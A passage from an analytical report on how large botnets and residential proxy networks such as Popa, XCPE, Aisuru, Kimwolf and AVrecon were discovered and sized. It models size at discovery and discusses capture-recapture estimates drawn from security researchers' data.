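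At that point Lumen was counting between 1.5 and 2.5 million addresses a day. A researcher at Nokia thought the true number might be much higher, because Nokia had seen 750,000 sources in 24 hours while watching only 26 of at least 359 relay servers. Scaling that up to all the relays gives more than 10 million. But Nokia also estimated that each relay served at least 35,000 clients at once, which makes 910,000 for the 26, more than the sources it saw in a whole day. Either many devices shared an address, or many connected to several relays, in which case scaling up would count the same devices repeatedly.

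On 2 July the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of NetNut's domains. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) puts NetNut at a minimum of two million devices, but calls the size of such networks extremely hard to estimate. Alarum promised to cooperate with the investigation. Its share price fell about 67 percent in the following week (Krebs on Security, 2026).

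### XCPE

On 2 November 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) announced the takedown of XCPE, a network of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. It attributed the malware with high confidence to Videostrong Technology, a Chinese manufacturer that sold criminal groups access to its customers' devices.

Videostrong got around Google's certification tests for Android devices by loading the malicious code only after a box had started for the first time. According to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026), the box then fetched its settings from a server and kept a connection open to receive orders. It could install apps silently, take screenshots and turn off Google's check for harmful apps. If an owner removed the main component, it returned after the next restart because a copy remained in a separate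 part of the box's storage.

The boxes earned money in at least two ways, by generating false advertising views and by running software from several proxy companies, including NetNut. After Synthient's work on Kimwolf, Synthient and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, bought popular TV boxes and took them apart. Krebs reports that Synthient found Videostrong's malware in boxes sold as MECOOL. The same malware turned up in karaoke machines, healthcare devices and advertising screens.

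The start date is vague. VPNLab's *Google takes down XCPE botnet of 1.3M Android TV boxes* (2026) quotes Google as saying Videostrong had built the code into many models "over multiple years". Synthient's founder considered 1.3 million a highly conservative count.

Google expects its action to cut off at least 10 million further devices that were not part of XCPE. Videostrong's criminal customers also spread their programs by other routes, and Google took down the domains that controlled those programs wherever they were running. Adding the two figures would give the reach of the whole operation against XCPE and its customers, but would greatly overstate the size of the botnet Videostrong built.

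### What follows from networks of this size

| Network | Active since | Size in an early description | Size at disruption | What helped expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | About 2014 | Nearly 200,000 proxies for sale (July 2022) | Already closed when police acted in May 2024 | Rented connections that led to free VPN programs |
| BADBOX 2.0 | After the BADBOX of 2023 | – | Over 10 million devices (July 2025) | Research by Google and two security companies |
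| IPIDEA | 2022 or earlier | 2.2 million active addresses (September 2022) | About 5 to 10 million a day (January 2026) | Analysis of free VPN apps |
| Popa | About 2022 | 1.5 to 2.5 million addresses a day (June 2026) | At least 2 million devices (July 2026) | Data copying through 1.4 million addresses |
| XCPE | Several years before 2026 | Over 1.3 million boxes (November 2026) | The same figure | Examination of TV boxes |

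A proxy botnet can evidently pass a million machines before the public learns what it consists of. IPIDEA is the clearest example, because Spur's count came more than three years before the action against it. The sizes for Popa and XCPE come from the weeks around their disruption, so they don't show how small either network was when a specialist first identified it. XLab had found some of Popa's control domains the year before.

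A botnet is harder to recognize when its owner appears legitimate. With Mirai, an analyst only had to show that a group of devices was scanning under common control. NetNut and 911 openly ran proxy networks, so the analyst had to show that the owners of the devices had not agreed to take part. That required studying the apps on the devices, and the companies could still blame a reseller or an affiliate for any missing consent. Meanwhile, the network could keep growing for years. Krebs on Security reported that Microleaves, another proxy service that used millions of Windows computers, had been in business for ten years when it accidentally exposed its user database in July 2022.

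Because the operators had to find customers, researchers could rent the proxies and see where their traffic came out, or install the software and wait for their own machine to go on sale. This kind of investigation does not depend on the number of bots, so it could have exposed 911 when it had a few thousand machines, if someone had thought it worth the effort.

The sizes of different proxy networks cannot be added together either, because Lumen often finds software from several networks on the same device. Nearly three-quarters of the addresses it attributes to one botnet, G3Proxy, appear in Spur's data as NetNut's. Across more than 30 botnets, Lumen counts close to 20 million distinct addresses a day.

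Lumen's records also cast doubt on the largest figure of 2026, the Dutch figure of 17 million. Lumen tracked a proxy service called ASOCKS, which Dutch police disrupted, and saw an average of 100,000 to 200,000 victims. ASOCKS appears to be the botnet that the NCSC announced in June. If Lumen could see most of it, the announced size was 85 to 170 times the usual live population. Lumen sees only part of internet traffic, but it would have had to miss about 99 percent of the bots for both figures to describe the same moment.

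Some specialists may recognise these networks long before they reach a million machines. Lumen looks for groups of devices that start communicating with the same server, and it reports that this often reveals a botnet as soon as a control server comes online. It has followed some proxy botnets for years without publicly naming them. If its description is accurate, Lumen may recognise a network when it has thousands of machines, while the public first hears of it at two million. However, Lumen sells protection based on this research, and its records would not include any botnet that its method missed.

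## How attacks expose a network and how quiet ones last

A flood attack is much easier to notice than the web requests that residential proxies relay. It works only if it overwhelms its target, and the traffic normally carries the addresses of the machines that sent it. In 2025 the operators of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets repeatedly broke the record for such attacks. Other operators kept their networks small or used them sparingly, and some of those networks ran for two or three years before anyone described them.

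### What the target of an attack can see

On 23 November 2025 a large cloud provider recorded a flood of 2.3 billion packets a second from 450,000 addresses. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* confirms that Kimwolf took part. Each address sent an average of about 5,000 packets a second, a thousand times the minimum rate at which the Mirai study counted an address as scanning. All the packets went to the target, whereas a scanner spreads its probes over the whole internet.

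The target's log is therefore a partial list of the botnet's members, because it leaves out every bot that did not take part. Eleven days after the November attack, XLab counted 1.83 million Kimwolf addresses in a single day, four times as many as the cloud provider had seen. A log can also include bots from other networks, or addresses that the attackers forged.

Spam reaches many recipients, including security companies, as Emotet's did. A bot that only waits for orders or relays a few web requests gives outsiders and the device's owner little to notice. Lumen's *Routers from the underground* points out that mining cryptocurrency slows a router and that flood attacks often bring complaints, while light relaying usually causes neither.

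A list of attacking addresses does not show which botnet they belong to, so XLab runs software that follows Aisuru's communication protocol and receives orders from its control servers as a bot would. When an order names a target that comes under attack at the same moment, the attack probably came from Aisuru. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025) uses these orders to link Aisuru to an attack on Brian Krebs's website in May 2025 and to one of 11.5 terabits (trillion bits) per second that September.

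### Aisuru's attacks and its enemies

XLab discovered the Aisuru botnet in August 2024, when its operators attacked Steam and Perfect World, which distributed the Chinese game *Black Myth: Wukong*. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* describes four waves of attacks on hundreds of servers in 13 regions, timed for when most players were online. The operators stopped in September, after XLab exposed the botnet, and returned with new versions in October and late November, according to *Botnets never die* (2025), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry.

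The earliest size in XLab's 2025 report is from the following April, when Aisuru passed 100,000 devices. An anonymous informant told XLab that one of the operators had just broken into the server that supplied updates for Totolink routers, so that routers downloaded the malware when they updated. XLab could not confirm who was involved, but its records supported parts of the story. A domain that the operators registered on 25 April to distribute the malware was among the world's 700,000 most popular within a month.

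Rival criminals then revealed the botnet's size. They competed with Aisuru's operators for the same devices, and many disliked them. In late April, someone replied to a Cloudflare post about a record attack, claiming the attack had come from 340,000 Totolink routers. A few days later, someone posted a screenshot of Aisuru's control panel on social media and tagged Interpol. The screenshot showed more than 300,000 active bots. If it was genuine, it shows the operators' own count of active bots, which outsiders rarely see before a takedown. XLab still put Aisuru at about 300,000 devices in September, as did KrebsOnSecurity (2025) in October.

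The attacks became much stronger over those months, even though the estimated number of devices hardly changed:

| Date in 2025 | Attack, in terabits per second | Share of each bot, if 300,000 took part equally |
|---|---|---|
| May | 6.35 | 21 megabits per second |
| September | 11.5 | 38 megabits per second |
| 31 October | 29.7 | 99 megabits per second |

The last figure is more than many home connections can upload, so other devices probably contributed. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* attributes the October attack to Aisuru alone. XLab suspects that Kimwolf took part in many attacks attributed to Aisuru and may have led some of them. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* cites the same 29.7 terabits in its account of Kimwolf. The record attacks showed that someone had a very large botnet, but it was not clear for a time that there were two.

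### How Kimwolf came to light

Synthient dates Kimwolf's activity to early August 2025. Lumen recognised it as a new botnet in early October, after noticing changes in the control servers. By the middle of that month Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. It had been adding hundreds of thousands of devices within weeks, so it probably had far fewer than 800,000 when Lumen identified it.

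XLab received its first sample on 24 October. It contained the name of a control domain then ranked second on Cloudflare's list of the world's most popular domains. A week later the domain was first, ahead of Google. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) explained in January that the domain ranked so high because the operators had told millions of bots to check in frequently, and the bots used Cloudflare's servers to look it up.

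This exposure did not require an attack. The bots only had to look up their control server's domain, as most bots do. A thousand devices looking it up equally often would not have brought the domain near the top of the chart, so in this case the botnet's size made it conspicuous.

The operators mostly used Kimwolf to relay traffic. XLab saw few attack orders before 19 November. Over about three days from that date, the operators sent 1.7 billion, aimed at addresses all over the world. XLab thought attacks on so many targets could do little damage and that the operators may have been showing off. American court documents attribute just over 25,000 attack commands to Kimwolf over its whole life. The two totals must count different things, perhaps target addresses in XLab's figure and orders in the court documents.

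Kimwolf's operators also drew attention by accident when they tried to connect 700,000 bots to I2P, a volunteer-run network for anonymous communication, as a backup way to send orders. The bots overwhelmed I2P. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in February that users began to complain about outages, and that the operators admitted responsibility on their Discord channel the same day. A few hundred bots could probably have joined unnoticed.

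### How many devices Kimwolf had

XLab took control of one of Kimwolf's domains at the start of December and used it as a sinkhole. It counted 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December, with 2.7 million different addresses over the three days. XLab concluded that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices, arguing that the sinkhole could count only the bots that tried this one domain. Somebody also took down other control domains on 4 December, which drove more bots to XLab's.

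Address churn makes that minimum less certain. The three daily counts average 1.56 million, and the three-day total is 1.73 times as large. The formula 1 + T/d gives this ratio if each device kept an address for about 1.75 days. In that case, about one million devices would have contacted the sinkhole on an average day, and 1.2 million on 4 December. This correction is rough because devices that people switch on only every second or third day would also raise the three-day total.

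Synthient's figures imply similar churn. It estimated that Kimwolf had just over two million devices but saw around 12 million addresses a week, or six per device. By the same formula, a device would have kept each address for 1.4 days.

Kimwolf therefore probably had at least a million devices in early December, and may have had two million if XLab's sinkhole missed half of them. Akamai, which helped with the later takedown, puts Aisuru and Kimwolf together at one to four million.

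### From Synthient's findings to an arrest

Synthient found that Kimwolf was growing so fast because its operators rented residential proxies, mainly from IPIDEA, and used them to reach other devices on the same home networks. Many TV boxes accept commands from anything on the home network without a password. A router normally blocks outside connections to such devices, but these commands came through a proxy already inside the network.

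Kimwolf left evidence in IPIDEA, the commercial proxy service it spread through. Synthient's honeypots recorded attempts from IPIDEA's network from 12 November and captured the malware on 1 December. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, found that new Kimwolf infections matched the addresses IPIDEA offered for rent one to one. Synthient also received a screenshot of the operators' internal dashboard in early November, and it could follow the botnet through the services that sold Kimwolf's own proxies. One group was advertising these proxies on Discord by early October.

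On 17 December Synthient warned 11 proxy companies about the weakness. IPIDEA fixed it by 28 December, and Synthient published its findings on 2 January 2026. Brundage told KrebsOnSecurity that after one takedown of its control servers, Kimwolf had grown from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. An observer who first noticed a botnet during such rapid growth could find it at almost any size.

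Publication slowed Kimwolf, but other botnets copied its way of spreading, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two lesser-known rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives a combined total of more than three million devices but does not break it down by botnet. Aisuru had lasted 19 months after XLab first described it.

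This action came about partly because some of the attacks hit US Department of Defense addresses, which led the department's own criminal investigators to take the case. On 20 May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of running Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had named the suspect in February, after attacks on its author and on Brundage that included false emergency calls meant to send armed police to Brundage's home. The suspect faces charges in Canada and the United States, which no court has yet tested. CyberMaterial reports, citing court records, that Kimwolf resumed operating after the March takedown.

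### Carna, which its author revealed

In 2012 an anonymous programmer broke into routers and other devices that had default passwords or none at all, about 420,000 of them by the programmer's own count, and used them to scan every address on the IPv4 internet. The public learned of this botnet, Carna, in March 2013, when the programmer published the results as *Internet Census 2012*.

Carna's author did not use it for floods or spam, so it had no victims with an urgent reason to investigate. But it scanned the whole internet, including every network telescope, and CAIDA later found its probes in the records of the San Diego telescope. The probes had been there for months, mixed in with other scanning traffic, before anyone is known to have recognised them. Carna might never have become known if its author had not announced it.

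### Routers that operators used sparingly

The four networks in this group consisted mainly of routers and similar equipment, which rarely runs antivirus software.

In May 2018, Cisco's research group Talos described the VPNFilter botnet, which it estimated had infected at least 500,000 devices in at least 54 countries and had existed since 2016 or earlier. The malware could spy on traffic and make a device unusable. Talos had been investigating for months, and it published before it had finished because a surge of new infections in Ukraine suggested that an attack might be coming. The 500,000 figure is therefore the botnet's size when Talos made it public. Talos must have recognised the network earlier, when it may have been smaller.

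AVrecon also ran for at least two years. A researcher mentioned a sample on Twitter in May 2021, but nobody described the extent of the network until Lumen did in July 2023. Its operators used the routers to click on advertisements and, Lumen suspects, to try common passwords on many accounts. Lumen found 15 control servers. Over 28 days, more than 70,000 addresses connected to them, about 41,000 on more than one day.

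The live population was smaller than either number. Lumen found that a bot lasted just over seven days on average, a quarter of the observation period. If that average covers all 70,000 addresses, about 17,500 were active on a typical day. If it covers only the 41,000, and the rest appeared for one day each, the number is closer to 11,000. Address changes have little effect on this estimate, because a router that uses four addresses for a week each still counts as one active address on any given day. As with Lumen's counts of Emotet, the true number may be higher.

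Raptor Train, a network of routers, cameras and storage devices used by hackers working for the Chinese state, dates from May 2020. Lumen came across it in mid-2023 while studying compromised routers, around the time it peaked at more than 60,000 active devices. The FBI disrupted it in September 2024, and the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* puts its size at more than 200,000 devices. Lumen's total was also above 200,000, but it included every device that had been in the network since 2020, so the official figure may be cumulative too.

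The KV-botnet was much smaller, with thousands of routers and firewalls when Lumen revealed it in December 2023. Lumen's *Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall* dates it to February 2022 or earlier. Volt Typhoon, another hacking group backed by the Chinese state, used it to pass data covertly while spying on American infrastructure. The group's break-ins became public in May 2023, including one at an infrastructure organisation in the American territory of Guam. SC Media reports that Lumen found the botnet after those attacks came to light. The importance of the victims gave investigators a strong reason to trace the connections back.

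Lumen says it has monitored one cluster of the KV-botnet, JDY, since 2022. The operators used JDY to search for vulnerable equipment, and most of the addresses it scanned belonged to networks of the US military and associated organisations. JDY shrank to its smallest size, about 650 bots, in January 2024, after the disclosure and an American operation against another part of the botnet, but Lumen could still follow it. By 2026 it had grown to more than 1,500 bots.

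### About 9,000 Asus routers and a few dozen requests

A network of Asus routers left the least evidence. In March 2025, GreyNoise, a company that runs honeypots around the world, noticed a few odd requests to its imitation Asus routers. It found only about 30 related requests over three months, as many as a Mirai bot scanning at five probes a second would send in six seconds.

The requests were unusual enough to examine individually, and they turned out to be attempts to give an outsider lasting access to the router. GreyNoise published its findings in May. By then Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, had found nearly 9,000 routers with the same alteration. GreyNoise had not seen anyone use them for an attack. The intruders may have been preparing a botnet for later use, so these routers only loosely fit the definition of one.

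GreyNoise recognized this attack from 30 requests because its decoys responded as real Asus routers would, which led the attackers to reveal what they were trying to do. Carna's scan of the entire internet went unrecognized because the network telescope that recorded its probes never replied to them.

### Do small or quiet networks escape notice?

The table gives the size of each network measured closest to when it was recognized. A live population comes first where one is available, but most of the figures date from publication, weeks or months after an analyst identified the network.

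| Network | Active since | Size | Date of that size | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-botnet | February 2022 or earlier | Thousands | December 2023 | Investigation of Volt Typhoon's break-ins |
| Asus routers | March 2025 or earlier | About 9,000 | May 2025 | About 30 requests, some of them to decoys |
| AVrecon | May 2021 or earlier | Perhaps 11,000 to 18,000 live; 41,000 addresses seen on more than one day | July 2023 | Connections to shared control servers |
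| Raptor Train | May 2020 | Over 60,000 live | Mid-2023 | Study of compromised routers |
| Carna | 2012 | About 420,000 | Published March 2013 | Its author's announcement |
| VPNFilter | 2016 or earlier | At least 500,000 | May 2018 | Months of research, then a surge of infections in Ukraine |
| Kimwolf | August 2025 | About 800,000 | Mid-October 2025 | Changes in control servers, then a domain more popular than Google's |
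| Aisuru | August 2024 or earlier | No figure for 2024; about 300,000 in April 2025 | – | Attack on game platforms |

Small networks can be discovered, despite a common claim that they escape notice. Four of the eight had fewer than 100,000 devices, and analysts found all four. Even smaller networks have come to light. In January 2024 an American operation shut down a network of hundreds of routers, which the Justice Department says Russian military intelligence controlled. Lumen says it followed JDY at 650 bots and has watched KadNap, a network of mostly Asus routers, since August 2025. KadNap now has more than 14,000 devices. VPNFilter, by contrast, operated for about two years and reached half a million devices.

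These examples show only that the claim does not hold for every botnet. Most of the smallest networks served governments, and their victims included organisations that security companies and intelligence agencies watch closely. Few people would look for a network of 2,000 routers that clicks on advertisements. An undiscovered network of this kind would be missing from the table, as it would be from any list of known botnets.

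Some traces also depend more on a botnet's size than others. Kimwolf's rise in the domain rankings and its disruption of I2P required hundreds of thousands of bots, but the requests that exposed the Asus routers could have come from an attacker who had not yet infected any devices.

The second claim is that quiet behaviour matters more than size, and how long each network lasted gives it some support. Lumen recognised Kimwolf within about two months of its first reported activity, and XLab recognised Aisuru from the first large Aisuru attack it observed. AVrecon and VPNFilter lasted about two years before anyone described them publicly, and Raptor Train was three years old when Lumen found it.

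Some networks don't fit this pattern. The Asus routers were almost silent, but GreyNoise still noticed the break-ins. The KV-botnet mostly relayed data, but its users broke into organisations that investigated. Proxy networks are quiet compared with floods, yet Lumen tracks more than 20 groups of proxy bots that regularly exceed 100,000 victims a day. Carna's bots, by contrast, probed the whole internet, and apparently nobody identified the network until its author disclosed it.

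The order of the table also seems to contradict the claim, because Kimwolf grew much faster than AVrecon. Kimwolf's behaviour led Lumen to recognise it sooner, but by then it was already much larger than AVrecon was after two years. AVrecon had at most 41,000 lasting infections 26 months after the first known sample, an average gain of about 1,600 a month. At that rate, Kimwolf would have had only about 3,000 devices after two months.

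## What the size at discovery measures

Kimwolf was far larger than AVrecon when Lumen recognised it, although it had existed for a much shorter time. A simple model shows how this can happen even when two botnets are equally easy to notice. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its main parameter for a real botnet.

### A model of growth and discovery

Suppose a botnet starts with one bot and grows exponentially, so that after t days it has

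N = e^(gt)

bots. The growth rate g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in days. Each bot also has a small chance λ per day of leading someone to recognise the network, whatever the other bots do. This discovery rate covers every route to recognition, from an owner who investigates a slow router to a honeypot that captures the malware.

With N bots, the risk of recognition is λN per day. Adding up the risk from the first day to day t gives

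(λ/g)(e^(gt) − 1) = (λ/g)(N − 1)

The chance of escaping a risk that adds up to x is e^(−x). The botnet therefore reaches N bots unrecognised with probability

exp(−(λ/g)(N − 1))

One minus this probability is D(N), the chance of recognition by size N. The number of bots at discovery, apart from the first bot, follows an exponential distribution with mean g/λ, so the average size at discovery is

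1 + g/λ

The detection threshold, where D(N) passes one half, is lower, at about 1 + 0.69g/λ.

Crop disease researchers use almost the same formula. *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen* (Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues, 2015) showed that the average share of plants infected at first discovery equals the epidemic's growth rate divided by the number of samples inspectors take per day. The rule matched spatial simulations and data from real epidemics. Plant inspectors know how many samples they take, but nobody knows λ for a botnet.

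### Equal discovery rates, unequal sizes

Let λ be one in a million per bot per day, so that a botnet of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of recognition each day. The results depend heavily on how fast the botnet grows:

| Doubling time | Average size at discovery | Size that 5 percent of botnets exceed | Time to reach the average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23,000 | 69,000 | 14 months |
| 7 days | 99,000 | 297,000 | 4 months |
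| 1 day | 693,000 | 2.1 million | 19 days |
| 76 minutes | 13 million | 39 million | 30 hours |

The doubling time in the last row is close to Mirai's average on its first day. The 13 million bots in that row far exceed the number of vulnerable devices Mirai could find, since Mirai peaked at about 600,000. The first and last botnets have the same λ, but the last is on average about 570 times as large at discovery, and it is recognised much sooner.

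A bot-day is one bot active for one day. Each bot-day carries a one in a million risk of discovery, so every botnet in the table accumulates a million bot-days on average before it is discovered. The slow botnet takes many months to do this, while the fast one has so many bots by its second day that it accumulates a million bot-days within hours.

### Evidence that a bot leaves only once

In this model, a bot adds to the risk of discovery every day it is active, but some evidence appears only when a bot joins, such as an antivirus alert during installation or the failed probes a worm sends while looking for its next victim. If each new bot has a single chance p of exposing the botnet, the telescope formula applies again, with bots in place of probes. *Evaluating Hospital-Based Surveillance for Outbreak Detection in Bangladesh* uses the same formula for disease outbreaks of different sizes.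 On average, the botnet has 1/p bots when one of them first exposes it. The growth rate drops out of the calculation, as the scan rate did for network telescopes. If p is 1 in 23,000, a botnet that doubles every 76 minutes and one that doubles every 30 days would both average 23,000 bots when first exposed.

An example from medicine is the Alpha variant of the coronavirus, which British laboratories first found in a sample from September 2020. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, assumed that a quarter of infections were reported and that laboratories sequenced 4.2 percent of those, so they would detect about one infection in 95. On these assumptions, the first person found to have the variant would be, on average, about the 95th to catch it, however fast it was spreading. But the sample was taken about a week after that person was infected,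 and the variant spread further in the meantime.

The 570-fold difference therefore applies to evidence that builds up over time, such as owners' complaints or traffic to a control server. Real botnets leave both kinds of evidence, so the effect of growth on size at discovery lies between the two calculations.

### A delay before recognition

If recognition comes L days after the trace that leads to it, the botnet grows by a factor of e^(gL) while nobody acts on the trace. The average size at recognition becomes

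(1 + g/λ) × e^(gL)

If a botnet doubles every 30 days, a week's delay raises its average size from 23,000 to 27,000. If it doubles daily, the same delay multiplies the average by 128, from 693,000 to 89 million.

*Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) found the same factor for plant diseases, which inspectors can't see until symptoms appear. The study compared visual inspection of British rhododendrons with a test that could detect a slow-spreading disease 11 days sooner. The disease grew by less than 4 percent in that time. The test also cost more and missed more infected plants, so visual inspection was the better use of money. By the same reasoning, analyzing malware samples faster would greatly limit a fast-spreading botnet but have little effect on a slow one.

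Analysts may also want several sightings before they take a pattern seriously. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* shows that the average size of an outbreak at detection rises in proportion to the number of cases needed to raise an alarm. The same is true in the botnet model, where requiring five independent sightings for recognition instead of one makes the average size at discovery about five times as large.

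### A ceiling on growth

No botnet can grow beyond the number of devices it is able to infect. Suppose that number is K, and that the botnet grows exponentially until it has infected them all, then stays at that size. It reaches the ceiling unrecognised with probability

exp(−(λ/g)(K − 1))

With 300,000 vulnerable devices and the same λ as before, a botnet that doubles every 30 days has about a two-in-a-million chance of infecting them all before it is discovered, compared with 98 percent for one that doubles every 76 minutes. The limit on devices reduces the faster botnet's average size at discovery from 13 million to about 297,000, only 13 times the slower botnet's average.

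A botnet at its ceiling would be the same size at discovery even if it were ten or a hundred times harder to notice, so its size would indicate how many devices were vulnerable but almost nothing about how visible the botnet was. Being harder to notice would only delay discovery. With 300,000 bots, recognition takes another 3.3 days on average if λ is one in a million, and 33 days if λ is one in ten million.

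### Real botnets in bot-days

Conficker and Mirai may have been about the same size when they were recognized, but they differ greatly in bot-days. When Phillip Porras noticed Conficker, it had been scanning for little more than six hours, and the telescope had recorded fewer than 115,000 machines an hour. That is fewer than 30,000 bot-days. Mirai had 64,500 devices after 20 hours and at most about 300,000 when the first public report appeared. If it did not shrink between those two points, it accumulated 1.9 million to 9 million bot-days.

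Mirai accumulated at least 60 times as many bot-days as Conficker before discovery. If both had the same discovery rate, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mirai's observers, because it uses Porras's initially private discovery of Conficker but the first public report of Mirai, which somebody may have recognised earlier. Still, it fits the other evidence that researchers were waiting for a worm like Conficker and not for one like Mirai.

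AVrecon had perhaps 11,000 to 18,000 live bots when Lumen described it, 26 months after the first known sample. If it had grown steadily from nothing, it would have accumulated four to seven million bot-days, which is within Mirai's range. This is surprising, because Mirai's bots scanned the whole internet while AVrecon's did little that outsiders would notice. On these rough figures, the difference in size between the two botnets doesn't suggest that each Mirai bot was harder to notice.

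### Where the model fails

A single mistake can expose a botnet of any size. Carna became known because its author announced it, and a screenshot of Aisuru's control panel revealed that botnet's size. Slow growth keeps a botnet small but gives its operator more time to make a mistake. Suppose the chance of an exposing mistake is one in 1,000 per day, however many bots there are. A botnet that takes 14 months to reach 23,000 bots has a 35 percent chance of such a mistake in that time, while one that reaches 13 million in 30 hours has about a 0.1 percent chance.

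Bots are also not detected independently of one another. A thousand infected computers in one company may have the same administrator, who will either notice the problem or miss it on all of them. Infected TV boxes of the same type all lack the signs that would warn their owners. Adding more bots of the same kind in the same place therefore increases the risk of detection by less than the model implies.

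The discovery rate can also change suddenly, as it did when Aisuru's operators made their botnet much easier to recognise by attacking game platforms in August 2024. Some evidence is left only by a very large botnet, such as Kimwolf's rise in the domain rankings, and the risk of discovery through such evidence grows faster than the number of bots.

More observers do not necessarily mean more chances of discovery. If ten companies buy malware samples from the same supplier, all ten will miss a program that never reaches the supplier. Once one company publishes a finding, the others can identify the same botnet within hours, so they may all seem to have been close to finding it.

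### Which botnets enter the record

Even if every botnet were equally visible per bot, the list of known botnets would contain too many large ones. Imagine 1,000 botnets in each of three sizes. All of them run for a year without growing, and λ is one in a million:

| Bots in each botnet | Chance of recognition within the year | Botnets that enter the record |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 percent | 70 |
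| 2,000 | 52 percent | 518 |
| 20,000 | 99.9 percent | 999 |

The average botnet in the record has about 13,000 bots, while the true average is 7,400. Takedown data are even less representative, because police and companies tend to choose botnets that are large or do serious harm. If they acted only against botnets of 20,000 bots, the takedown data would contain no evidence of smaller ones.

Botnets that grew quickly at the start are also overrepresented in the record. Czuppon and colleagues simulated outbreaks that began with one infected person, many of which died out. By chance, the surviving outbreaks had typically grown faster than average in their first days. Many botnets presumably fail early too, when the operator loses interest or a bug stops the spread, and researchers seldom study those. The early growth of well-known worms is therefore a poor guide to how a new one will start.

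Differences in visibility matter even more. Suppose all botnets double every 30 days, but half are conspicuous, with a λ of one in 100,000, and half are quiet, with a λ of one in ten million. By the time a botnet has 23,000 bots, the chance that it is still unknown is less than one in 20,000 if it is conspicuous and 90 percent if it is quiet. Anyone who estimated λ from botnets recognised below that size would be studying mostly conspicuous ones and would greatly underestimate how large the quiet ones can become.

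### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, tag them and release them, then take a second catch and see what share of it has tags. The same calculation works with two observers' lists of botnets. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning. If the first observer found n₁ botnets, the second found n₂ and both lists contain m of them, then the first observer found a share m/n₂ of the second observer's botnets. If that is also the share the first observer found of all botnets, the total is

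n₁ × n₂ / m

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate uses the overlap between two lists of botnets to estimate the total number. In an invented example, one security company knows of 60 botnets, another knows of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12, or 200. The companies know of 88 botnets between them, which leaves an estimated 112 unseen.

The estimate is only as good as its assumptions, and botnets violate most of them:

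- The observers must work independently. If the first company tells the second about 12 more of its botnets, the second list grows to 52 and the overlap to 24. The estimate falls to 130, although the true number is still 200.
- Every botnet must be equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous botnets and 100 quiet ones, and each company independently finds half of the first group and 5 percent of the second. Each list then has 55 entries, with about 25 in common, and the estimate is only about 120.
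- The population must stay the same while the observers compile their lists. Botnets that appear or shut down between the two lists reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.
- The observers must recognise when they have found the same botnet. Security companies often use different names for the same malware, and a missed match also makes the total look larger.

If one company studies routers and the other studies email malware, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high. Errors in opposite directions may cancel, but it is impossible to tell from the lists alone whether they have. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. It halves if the lists share two botnets instead of one.

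### An estimate that researchers could check

Researchers have tested this kind of estimate on flood attacks, but not on botnets. In an amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to public servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Honeypots can imitate these servers and record the attacks that try to use them.

For *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*, Thomas, Clayton and Beresford (2017) ran a median of 65 of these honeypots and recorded 5.18 million attacks. They estimated from the overlap between the honeypots' records that they were seeing 85.1 to 96.6 percent of all attacks of this type. Sixteen of the honeypots had neighbouring addresses and were not fully independent, which they allowed for in their analysis.

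In *A Data-driven View on Methods to Detect Reflective Amplification DDoS Attacks Using Honeypots*, Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023) later compared the same network of honeypots with the records of a leading company that protects websites against flooding attacks. They found that sizeable honeypot networks detected at most 11 percent of the attacks on the company's customers. Several years separate the two studies, and the company's customers are not typical victims, but 11 percent is still hard to reconcile with the earlier study's figure of 85 percent or more.

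The likely explanation is that the honeypots resembled one another. To avoid harming victims, they sent only small replies and soon stopped answering, which made them unattractive to attackers who wanted large replies. An attacker using a list of powerful servers would skip every honeypot, and the attack would appear in none of their records. The honeypots' records overlapped heavily for the attacks they could see, so the calculation wrongly indicated near-complete coverage.

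Attackers could also stay below the honeypots' thresholds. Thomas and colleagues' network counted an event as an attack only when a single honeypot received more than five packets. Nawrocki and colleagues calculated that an attacker could use 2.3 million public time servers to send a victim one gigabit per second for five minutes with only about two requests to each server.

Observers that use different methods disagree more. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared ten sets of attack records from companies and universities over four years and found more differences than similarities. The overlap between two similar botnet observers, such as two operators of router honeypots, is therefore weak evidence about the botnets that neither operator's honeypots attract.

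### Searching old records for missed attacks

Researchers can also learn what observers missed by searching older data for things identified since. Lever, Kotzias and colleagues (2017), in *A Lustrum of Malware Network Communication*, did this for the domains that malware contacts. They collected the results of running 26.8 million malware samples in controlled environments between 2011 and 2015, and removed harmless domains as far as they could. They then searched a large American internet provider's lookup records for the remaining domains.

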